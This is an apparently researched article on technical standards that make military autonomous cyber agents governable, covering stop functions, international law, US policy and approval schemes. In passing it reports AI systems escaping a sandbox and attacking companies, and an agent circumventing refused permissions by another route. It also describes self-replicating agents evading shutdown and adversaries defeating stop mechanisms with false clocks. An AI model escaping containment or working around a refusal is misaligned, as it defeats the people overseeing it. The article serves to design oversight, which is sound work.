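# Technical standards for governable autonomous systems and their use in military cyber operations

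## What it means for a system to be governable, and why cyber operations are a hard case

A governable autonomous system is designed to let people detect unintended behaviour and correct or stop the system while it is running. The United States and NATO have both listed governability among their principles for the responsible military use of artificial intelligence. A technical standard turns such a principle into requirements that engineers can build to and testers can check. In cyber operations, armed forces defend their own computer networks or penetrate and disrupt an adversary's. Standards for these operations are harder to write than standards for aircraft or vehicles because the system is software that may run in many places at once, some of them under enemy control.

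Demand for such software is growing faster than the rules for it. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the US cyber strategy of March 2026 pledges rapid adoption of agentic AI (AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by itself) for both network defence and disruption. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes a "control deficit", a widening gap between what these systems can do and how well people can govern them. It finds the policy frameworks for designing and fielding such systems largely undefined. Part of the problem is circular, because commanders hold back systems they do not trust, and rule-makers who have seen little real use then write rules that are too strict or too loose. Unintended behaviour has already done damage outside the laboratory.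 OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and attacked other companies, although Just Security notes that OpenAI had taken steps to contain them.

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the problem. A defensive agent monitors a military network of 10,000 machines for signs of intrusion and is allowed to isolate a machine by cutting its connections to everything except the management servers. An offensive agent has a commander's authority to act against one named adversary network for 72 hours. Each has a controller, the authorised person or outside system that controls it. The defensive agent could mistakenly cut a headquarters off from its own supply records. The offensive agent could enter a network whose owner has no part in the conflict, or continue operating after the 72 hours end.

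### The wording of the principle

The American wording begins with the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* of October 2019. The board was an independent committee that advised the Pentagon's leaders. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives the version that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 contains a third version.

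| | Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended consequences" |
| Means of stopping | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" | steps such as disengagement or deactivation |
| Grounds for stopping | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" | unintended behaviour |
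| Operators | no wording | no wording | "appropriate human-machine interaction" |

The phrase "human or automated" was a compromise. The board had argued over whether to explicitly require that humans be able to switch a system off, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* explains that a system slow enough for a person to interrupt would in many cases lose its purpose, and concludes that the board did insist on an off switch, automatic if necessary. The board is more guarded in its own footnote. There it raises the idea of AI systems that operators can disable completely, but notes that the Pentagon already has non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI could constrain the department. It also calls the fear of AI systems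 learning to disobey "not unreasonable".

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the 2020 changes to lawyers and said the spirit of the text had survived. The change still makes the text less useful to someone drafting a standard. Neither version guarantees that a human can stop the system, since the "or" in the board's 2019 text allows an automatic cut-out alone, but the 2019 text at least presented the designer with the choice. Under the 2020 text, a supplier could claim compliance with only a button on an operator's console or only an automatic cut-out. A cyber standard needs to require both.

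The word "escalatory" referred to a hazard that ordinary testing misses. A system can behave as its designers intended at every step, yet its exchanges with an adversary's system can leave both sides in a worse position. The board compared this to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. It based its remedies on the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. Brookings lists the military equivalents as caps on the force a system may use, separation of AI cyber systems from one another, and layered authorisations. On a broad reading, "unintended behavior" in the 2020 text still covers escalation, but the text gives testers no particular reason to put two opposing agents on one test network and observe how they affect each other.

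All three versions also share a gap, because they provide only for stopping a system that misbehaves. A commander may need to stop one that is working perfectly, say because a ceasefire has begun. A standard should tie the stop to the controller's command, whatever the reason for it. ("Stop" here covers both of the American verbs. In ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification on controllable AI, "disengagement" means that a controller gives up control, which is nearly the opposite.)

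The Defense Innovation Board's commentary is more useful to an engineer than its principle. The board wanted designers to list in advance the ways a system can fail, including enemy manipulation, influences missing from the designers' model, self-modification, and breakdowns between operator and machine. It explained that "harm" may include harm to the Pentagon's own infrastructure, communications and ability to make decisions, which is the kind a defensive agent is most likely to do. It also asked for architectures that allow a system to be isolated or safely interrupted, and warned that this is difficult for systems that keep learning, because an interruption can distort what they learn. The board wanted high-risk systems to detect when they have left their intended domain of use, and then either refer back to a human operator or halt.

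NATO's phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction" includes the operator but leaves later documents to define "appropriate". Before the alliance had a strategy, NATO (2020) observed that a principle of governability may imply specific design requirements. NATO (2022) set up a review board to help put the principles into practice, and the later revised strategy keeps all six principles and still lists standards, assessment templates and testing among its desired outcomes. The Pentagon now keeps its 2020 announcement in a historical collection with a warning that the contents may be outdated, so a drafter should confirm which text is in force before citing it.

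### From a principle to a requirement

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that the Pentagon's principles are not enough for people who write contracts and build systems, who need terms that each cover one concept. "Governable" covers several, so CSET suggested dropping it. The part about fulfilling intended functions would fall under "accuracy" and the part about deactivation under "safe", two terms from a draft risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency. CSET is right about the problem, but its solution suits cyber operations less well, since "safe" is an odd word for software whose purpose may be to disrupt an adversary's equipment. A drafter can keep "governable" as a heading and write separate requirements beneath it.

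Principles, policies, technical standards and interface designs are easy to confuse. A principle states an aim. A policy assigns duties to people, such as approving and reviewing systems, as US Directive 3000.09 does for autonomy in weapons. A technical standard sets requirements for the product, each with a value to meet and a test. An interface design is one supplier's way of meeting the standard, including where the stop button sits, what message it sends and what the screen shows afterwards. Success at one level can hide failure at another. For example, a unit can comply fully with its policy by appointing an officer responsible for an agent that has no working stop function. Similarly, a prominent stop button doesn't show how quickly the agent halts.

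Take the Pentagon's "ability to disengage or deactivate" and apply it to the defensive agent. The phrase leaves open who gives the command, when the clock starts, what counts as stopped, how long the agent may take and under what conditions. A requirement has to answer all of that:

> No instance of the agent shall start a new isolation more than 10 seconds after the controller issues a stop command, with the network at 90 per cent of its rated load and any one management server out of service.

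The 10-second limit should come from the harm the commander can tolerate. Suppose the agent isolates at most 5 machines a second, and the commander can accept 50 more wrongful isolations after ordering a stop. The agent must then stop within 50 ÷ 5 = 10 seconds. If it could isolate 100 machines a second, the same tolerance would require it to stop within half a second, and the drafter might do better to cap the rate than to demand a faster stop.

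To test this, a team runs the agent on a replica of the network, provokes it into isolating machines at full rate, and sends the stop command at a random moment. The network's switches record the time of the last isolation, so the result does not depend on the agent's own log. A trial fails if any isolation starts more than ten seconds after the command. The number of trials needed depends on the claim. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 299 clean trials in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. So 299 passes in a row support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the stop fails less than once in a hundred attempts. That holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real conditions. Different tests are needed for an intruder who tampers with the command channel, because such tampering is not a random fault.

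Even a perfect score leaves out part of the delay that determines how many machines are lost to a malfunction. That number is the isolation rate multiplied by the whole delay, from the first error to the last isolation. If the agent isolates 5 machines a second, the controller takes 90 seconds to notice the fault and decide, and the agent takes 10 seconds to stop, the loss is 5 × 100 = 500 machines, a twentieth of the network. Of these, 450 are lost before the controller presses the button. An automatic pause after 100 isolations would take effect after 20 seconds. This is the practical case for restoring the board's word "automated", alongside a human stop.

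### What counts as an autonomous cyber capability

A standard also has to define which software it covers. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) defines an autonomous cyber capability as software that responds to its surroundings and works towards a goal people have set in advance, "without direct or real-time human control". On this view, autonomy is itself a form of control, which people exercise before they switch the software on. The definition applies whatever technique the software uses, so it covers many ordinary firewalls as well as systems that learn. Autonomy also comes in degrees and may vary between the functions of a single system. Dotterrer and colleagues use "agents" more narrowly, for systems built on large language models and "capable of action without direct human oversight".

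Haataja's broader scope suits a standard better, because a script with fixed rules can isolate 10,000 machines as thoroughly as a language model can. The narrower definition does highlight a weakness of language models, which take in instructions and data as one stream. Dotterrer and colleagues conclude that a model has no principled way to tell a command it should execute from text it should merely process. This matters a great deal for an agent that works on enemy machines and reads text the enemy wrote. Haataja allows that a learning system may choose its own low-level steps while people fix its goal, but the OpenAI incident suggests that a system can cause a lot of trouble even within those limits.

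The definitions also differ in whether the system lacks human control or human oversight. A governable system may act without control of each step, but people must still oversee it. A standard that included "without oversight" in its definition could therefore exclude the systems it is meant to cover. A workable definition is software that carries out tasks in computer networks without real-time human control of each action.

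The same software can both defend and attack. Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, repaired flaws in its own programs, exploited flaws in its opponents', and decided for itself how to divide its effort. It is therefore more useful to classify actions by whose machines they affect than to classify products as defensive or offensive. On its own network, a force has administrative rights and can build in whatever controls it likes, and Haataja finds that a state may lawfully use these capabilities where the effects stay within its own territory or jurisdiction. Effects in another state can break international law. An automatic "hack-back" is a defensive measure that strikes the apparent source of an attack. Haataja regards it as legally harder than a planned offensive operation because the software would have to make complex judgements of law and fact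 at the moment of response, whereas people can generally assess the foreseeable effects of a planned operation beforehand. If the defensive agent ever reached beyond its 10,000 machines, a standard should treat that action as offensive, even if the product is labelled defensive.

### How software differs from a drone

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a drone that escapes control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so a single rogue platform resembles an industrial accident. Software doesn't need these supplies, and it can copy itself. Once copies sit in several networks, cutting one link or seizing one machine no longer stops them all. Dubber and Lazar extend the argument to an AI model that spreads its parts across the world and replaces those it loses. They concede that delay and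 limited bandwidth would hamper such a system, and in 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent. A standard can rest on a much smaller claim. As soon as two copies exist, "stop the system" is ambiguous, and a test that stops one of them proves little, which is why the requirement above uses the words "no instance".

A drone's maker chooses its processor, its sensors and the wiring between the stop circuit and the motors, but an offensive cyber agent runs on a computer that belongs to the adversary. The agent relies on that computer's operating system for the time and for the network addresses and machine names it uses to work out where it is. An owner who finds the agent can pause it, copy it, alter it or give it a false clock. If a 72-hour limit on its operation depends on that clock, the owner can extend it for as long as they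 like. A safety monitor on the same computer is just as exposed. A defensive agent is better placed because its own side administers the machines. But its job is to deal with intruders, and on any machine that an intruder has fully taken over, it is as exposed as the offensive agent.

Either agent can act faster than people can review. The Defense Innovation Board accepted that scale, time and cost keep humans from being "in the loop" all the time, and Dotterrer and colleagues expect defenders to face attacks that progress as fast as a language model generates text. Cyber operations differ from physical ones more in the number of decisions than in speed, because some physical weapons are also fast and some cannot be recalled. A missile strikes once, but the defensive agent might make 3,000 small decisions in a day, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need more than eight hours.

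The offensive agent may also have to stay silent. A drone's crew generally wants a steady stream of position and status reports, but when an agent on an adversary's network sends its controller such reports, the adversary may notice the traffic and discover the operation. Sometimes the agent has no channel to its controller at all. Stuxnet, malware reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Haataja notes that its developers could control it through outside servers, but the plant's computers had no outside connection, so the developers had to put every function into the code beforehand. An agent in that position can meet the Pentagon's principle only through limits built into it, such as an expiry time, and it may have to read the time from the adversary's clock.

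## The laws and policies a specification has to satisfy

No treaty sets technical requirements for military cyber agents. A drafter has to derive them from the legal duties of states, commanders and the officials who acquire weapons. For each duty, the drafter asks what a person needs to know or be able to do to carry it out, and then which system function would make that possible. Finally, the drafter sets a value for that function and a test for it, as with the ten-second stop.

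### Deriving functions from Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs how states fight international armed conflicts. Britain and most other NATO members are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the treaty's rules as customary law.

| Duty | What people must be able to do | Function the system needs |
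| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Know which machine the agent will act on and what it is used for | Identify a target |
| Proportionality (Article 51) | Forecast the harm to civilians | Estimate effects |
| Cancelling or suspending an attack (Article 57) | Learn that the facts have changed, and call the attack off | Observe and abort |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Judge before adoption whether any use would be unlawful | Behave consistently enough to test |

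Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An address on a target list cannot establish this, because the adversary may reassign the address to a different machine or put the same machine to civilian use. The offensive agent therefore has to identify both the machine and its use, and check them again as the information ages.

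How often the agent should check depends on how fast the network changes. Suppose a machine changes its use once every 30 days on average. The chance that it has changed within t days of the last check is 1 − e^(−t/30). If planners checked the machine only at the start of the 72-hour mission, that chance is about 9.5 per cent by the end. To keep it below 0.5 per cent, the agent must have checked within the previous 3.6 hours. The formula assumes that changes are random, so it fails against an adversary who has noticed the agent and is deliberately moving services.

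Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can help assess only the harm. It might find that a fuel depot's database shares a server with a clinic's patient records, but it can't determine how much the shutdown would help the campaign, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the two. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office has doubts about machines making such assessments at all. The specification should therefore require the agent to estimate an action's effects and report the uncertainty. The commander sets a ceiling on civilian harm before the mission, and the agent refuses any action whose estimated harm exceeds the ceiling or whose effects it cannot estimate.

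Article 57 obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Observing and aborting are of little use without each other, and the observation has to come early enough to abort the attack. Suppose an offensive agent contacts its controller every six hours, and each action takes effect two hours after the agent selects a target. If selections fall at random between contacts, the controller gets a chance to intervene in only a third of cases (2 ÷ 6). The drafter can shorten the time between contacts, lengthen the delay before each action takes effect to six hours, or have the agent repeat the checks itself just before it acts.

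Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers need evidence of how a particular version behaves and under what conditions, and the commander's authorised limits should include those conditions. This evidence is hard to produce for systems that learn. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, Haataja observes that Stuxnet's designers knew the hardware and software at the Iranian plant and could test against it, whereas a system that receives only a goal and some boundaries may behave in ways its developers do not know. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a weapon able to learn and reprogram itself in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required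 before it can lawfully be fielded. A specification can forbid retraining during a mission and require a fresh review of each retrained version. These rules only partly solve the problem for an agent built on a language model, because the notes it keeps and the text it reads can still change its behaviour.

### What "feasible" and "attack" leave open

Some of these duties require effort rather than a particular result. Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A fixed interval between checks cannot satisfy this duty by itself. An agent that checks its target every 3.6 hours may meet the specification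 and still leave its commander in breach, if one more check just before acting would have had no drawback. The interval can serve as a minimum requirement, but the standard should also require a final check whenever conditions allow one.

Design decisions also determine what will be feasible later. The duty to cancel an attack depends on a problem becoming apparent, and Britain's stated understanding is that it binds only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel. Taken alone, this rewards bad design, because an agent with no channel to its controller can't report a problem or be recalled, so the duty never applies. But Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon. If an agent that the controller can call off would do the same job, and using it is feasible, the commander should choose that one. Many missiles can't be recalled after launch and are still lawful, so the abort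 function has a firmer legal basis as a precaution in choosing the weapon than as a treaty requirement for every weapon.

"Attack" is harder to interpret than "feasible". Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and most of the rules above apply only to attacks. Suppose the offensive agent shuts down a supply server for two days, and it then restarts undamaged. Israel's published position requires expected death, injury or physical damage, so the shutdown would not count as an attack. It would count as one under the French position, which includes operations that stop equipment from providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also treats disabling a computer or network as an attack.

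The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding account of cyber law by international experts, falls between these positions. Its definition of an attack covers operations reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects, and a majority of its experts counted loss of function as damage if the repair requires new physical components. A majority also held that data is not an "object", so deleting civilian records would often fall outside these rules.

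A specification can avoid relying on either reading by requiring the target check, the estimate of effects and the abort function for every action that disables a machine or destroys data, however a government classifies the action legally. This slows the agent somewhat where a government follows the narrow reading, but a coalition may include a state that follows the broad one, and governments do revise their positions. The protocol's general duty of "constant care" to spare civilians also applies to military operations as a whole, so the agent must take some precautions even under the narrow reading.

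### When the effects reach another state

States run many cyber operations outside armed conflict, where Additional Protocol I does not generally apply. Haataja analyses the rules that do, which concern the use of force, self-defence, intervention and sovereignty. (Self-defence depends on an "armed attack", a term in the UN Charter that most states reserve for the gravest uses of force. It is a different test from "attack" in the protocol.)

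Many states judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its "scale and effects" with those of conventional weapons. An operation that causes physical damage or injury will probably qualify. Intent makes no difference, so if a programming error causes that level of damage in a third country, the state that launched the agent has still broken the law. Intent is also irrelevant to violations of sovereignty, but it matters for unlawful intervention, which means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide freely. A government can't excuse the damage by pointing to a malfunction, so keeping an agent within bounds is a legal requirement in its own right.

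States disagree about how much it takes to violate sovereignty, and Stuxnet shows why this matters for a specification. It spread to computers in other countries but delivered its destructive payload only in Iran. The French and Iranian positions suggest that any unauthorised penetration is a violation, so under them the spread alone would be unlawful. New Zealand does not count every intrusion, and Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a state can break. Stuxnet would have satisfied a specification that limited only where an agent may cause damage, so the offensive agent also needs a limit on which machines it may enter.

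Haataja examines automatic hack-backs through a hypothetical system called Chaos, which defends state A. When blocking hostile traffic fails, Chaos traces the source and disrupts computers in state B. If the effects in B amounted to a use of force, A would have to show that it had suffered an armed attack, that force was necessary, and that the response was proportionate. These judgements draw on political and strategic information that network traffic does not contain. The defensive agent's specification should therefore leave out hack-backs unless commanders have a specific need for them and are prepared to put the function through weapons review.

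### Directive 3000.09 and its exclusion of cyber

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not apply to cyber capabilities. Paragraph 1.1.b(1) excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the 2012 version had a similar clause. Without the exclusion, the directive might well cover the offensive agent, because it applies to non-lethal and "non-kinetic" force as well as explosives.

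The exclusion exempts the offensive agent from the directive's testing rules and from its senior review, in which three top officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's ethical principles, including governability, still apply because they cover its AI capabilities in general. Separate directives that 3000.09 cites still require legal review of weapons, and a 2011 Air Force instruction already required legal review of cyber capabilities as well as weapons.

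Someone drafting a cyber specification can still borrow from the directive. It requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, or else to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. This suits the 72-hour agent if a list of networks replaces the area, but an agent without a communication channel cannot ask for input, so the cyber version would have to make ending the engagement the default. The directive also requires interfaces that trained operators readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions.

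The directive requires an approved weapon to go through senior review again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. Cyber software may change every week, so a drafter would have to define which changes count as substantial. The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", also needs a definition, since a tester can't measure "appropriate".

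### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that it announced an "AI-first" force and set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the strategy came with a demand that suppliers allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon retaliated against the company in February and March. Yet according to The Cipher Brief, a revised contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency dropped the "any lawful use" wording and restricted the processing of data on Americans. A drafter should still assume that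 the supplier's usage policy will not restrain the system, and write every limit into the specification or the commander's orders.

On 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, whether its policy was keeping pace with the growth of autonomous weapons. "It absolutely needs updating," Michael replied, citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. According to The Cipher Brief, his examples were mine-hunting systems for the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that would have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch; none concerned cyber operations. He wanted the policy to recognise different levels of risk and expected it to change more often.

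On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have been published by early December. The 2023 version is therefore the one to use, though a drafter should check the Pentagon's directives website before citing it. The content of the revision is also disputed. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

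Other parts of the memorandum may matter more for cyber, because they are not confined to weapons:

- **Controllability.** AI systems in national security must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This comes close to governability, and the duty to correct doesn't depend on a particular kind of fault.
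- **Control by suppliers.** No company or adversary may have the capability to disable or degrade a system that forces depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A stop function that only the supplier can operate would breach this. So, probably, would a model on the supplier's own servers that the supplier could switch off.
- **New rules and tests.** The memorandum orders a policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, and standard testing methods within 120. The defensive agent would probably come under the policy, since military networks are often national security systems.

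The memorandum also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024, and its associated guidance. The framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum listed prohibited uses of AI and minimum practices for managing risk. A specification that cites the framework needs a new authority for those requirements.

Congress has been considering firmer limits in competing versions of the annual defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. A Senate committee approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that, according to Small Wars Journal, would block the removal of people from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports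 that the Senate bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require incident reports to Congress. A drafter can't cite these proposals as requirements, but the House provision would set a useful precedent for cyber because it would extend the directive beyond weapons to the software that helps choose targets.

Existing policies may have little effect on engineering. In October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. As an explanation, GAO's Alissa Czyz told KJZZ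 that the tenets came in a memo, not in a department instruction. A requirement that only asks a supplier to "follow responsible-AI principles" is unlikely to have more effect.

### Europe, the United Nations and NATO

The European Union's AI Act offers drafters of military specifications little direct help, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that their use is "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. But if a company sells the same network-protection agent to an army and a hospital group, the Act still covers the civilian use, and if that use is high-risk, people must be able to stop the system. A drafter may therefore find that a commercial product already has some of the controls the military needs.

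The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is broader than Directive 3000.09 but not legally binding. It covers military AI in general and makes no exception for cyber, so it applies to the systems that the directive leaves out. Its measures include legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life, and safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The deactivation safeguard closely follows the Pentagon's wording and likewise applies only when a system behaves in unintended ways.

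The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for government experts to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before. At the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Existing humanitarian law still applies.

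The eventual instrument seems unlikely to cover cyber agents. The experts' agreed definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers systems "capable of" engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without human intervention. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad, because falling debris can make a system lethal even if it only shoots at objects. By the same reasoning, an agent able to shut down a hospital's computers might qualify, while one that can only isolate office machines would not. It is also unclear whether software counts as a conventional weapon. The UN has discussed state conduct in cyberspace in separate groups, and Haataja found that those groups largely ignored autonomy.

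Britain and NATO use flexible language about the human role. The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, cites the British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* summarised a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. Other NATO members were debating similar changes. These were only deliberations, but the published phrases are loose enough that such a change would not require amending them. A specification that asks only for "human oversight in accordance with national policy" could therefore change in meaning without any change to its text. If it instead named the actions that need a person's approval, a government that later wanted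 less human control would have to amend it openly.

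## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A drafter decides which actions need approval by listing everything the system can do and rating each action for severity, reversibility and the time available. The ratings determine how closely a person has to be involved. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four modes of human oversight for AI in power grids and other infrastructure. Adapted to a cyber standard, the strictest mode is approval of each action, where the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under approval of a class, a person approves in advance every action that meets stated conditions. Under supervision with a veto, the system announces an action, waits a fixed time, and goes ahead unless someone objects. The remaining actions need no approval.

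The list of actions should come from the permissions the software holds, because a supplier's description covers only what the software is meant to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Nobody can rate "run a script" as a single action, so the specification should replace it with named operations such as "isolate a machine".

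Severity is the worst credible result of a wrong action, and it depends on the machine's role as well as the command. To rate reversibility, testers carry out the action on a replica network and time the recovery. They should stop timing when the affected unit can work again. Reconnecting a supply server may take two minutes, but reconnection doesn't recover the orders the server missed. The time available is how long the action can wait before delay does more harm than a mistake would. Approval, including the wait in the reviewer's queue, has to fit within that time.

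| Action | Severity | Can the operator undo it? | Time available | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a machine's logs on the home network | Negligible | Nothing to undo | Any | No approval |
| Isolate an office workstation | Marginal | Yes, in minutes | Seconds | Approval of the class |
| Suspend 20 dormant user accounts | Marginal | Yes, within an hour | 15 minutes | Veto within 10 minutes |
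| Wipe an isolated server | Critical | Only with a good backup | Hours | Approval of each action |
| Shut down a server on the adversary's network | Critical | Not dependably | Hours | Approval of each action |

If an action is severe and irreversible and there is no time for a person to approve it, the drafter should not let the system take it and should look for a reversible action that gives a person time to decide. For instance, once the defensive agent has isolated an infected server, a person can take hours to decide whether to wipe it.

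Under a veto rule, silence counts as consent, so the system needs confirmation that its notice reached someone on duty. Without confirmation, it should treat the action as refused. For an offensive agent with no channel to its controller, the commander has to approve the particular target and effect before launch.

Refusals need a defined scope too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several permission requests and then seeing the agent carry on by another route. If a reviewer refuses to let a defensive agent isolate a server, the agent might get the same result by blocking the server's ports. The refusal should therefore cover any method of producing the same effect.

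### How control and severity set the amount of testing

MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), is the Department of Defense's standard method for finding hazards and reducing risk. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 of September 2023 as the current edition. Change 1 added civilian harm to the standard. Hales's summary in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) mentions no change to the software tables.

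For most hazards, the standard combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. But engineers can't estimate how often a new program will fail from past data, as they can with hardware. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. Control and severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, shown in the four right-hand columns:

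| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous | Controls equipment, with no chance for an outside control to detect a fault and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that an outside control must complete, with independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
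| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it can omit the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. A programme that skips index 1 work must record the software's contribution to risk as high. Its manager must then either fund the work or prepare a formal assessment so that the proper authority can accept the risk.

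Suppose that wrongly isolating a supply server could cost $2 million. The standard counts losses from $1 million up to $10 million as critical. A defensive agent that nothing can interrupt falls in category 1 (autonomous) and gets index 1. If an independent monitor holds each server isolation for a minute, long enough to catch a fault, the agent moves to category 2 (semi-autonomous) and index 2. If a person must complete each isolation, and independent safeguards cover each hazard, the agent reaches category 3 and index 3. The standard uses "autonomous" much more narrowly than people ordinarily do, so a cyber agent with a working monitor may count as semi-autonomous.

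Money is a poor measure of some military harms, since a headquarters that loses its communications for six hours may lose a battle at little financial cost. The control categories also refer to hardware, which a cyber agent often affects only indirectly. The standard lets programmes tailor its tables with formal approval. One U.S. Air Force engineering complex, for example, renamed the control categories and merged the medium and low risk levels. A cyber programme could define "critical" to include the loss of a command function for more than an hour.

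A drafter should be more careful about letting human approval reduce the required testing. Procedures and training are the least effective ways to reduce risk in the standard's ranking, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone for critical or catastrophic hazards. Approval by a hurried reviewer is close to a procedure. Whether approval justifies less testing depends on how many bad proposals reviewers catch.

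### How often reviewers catch a bad proposal

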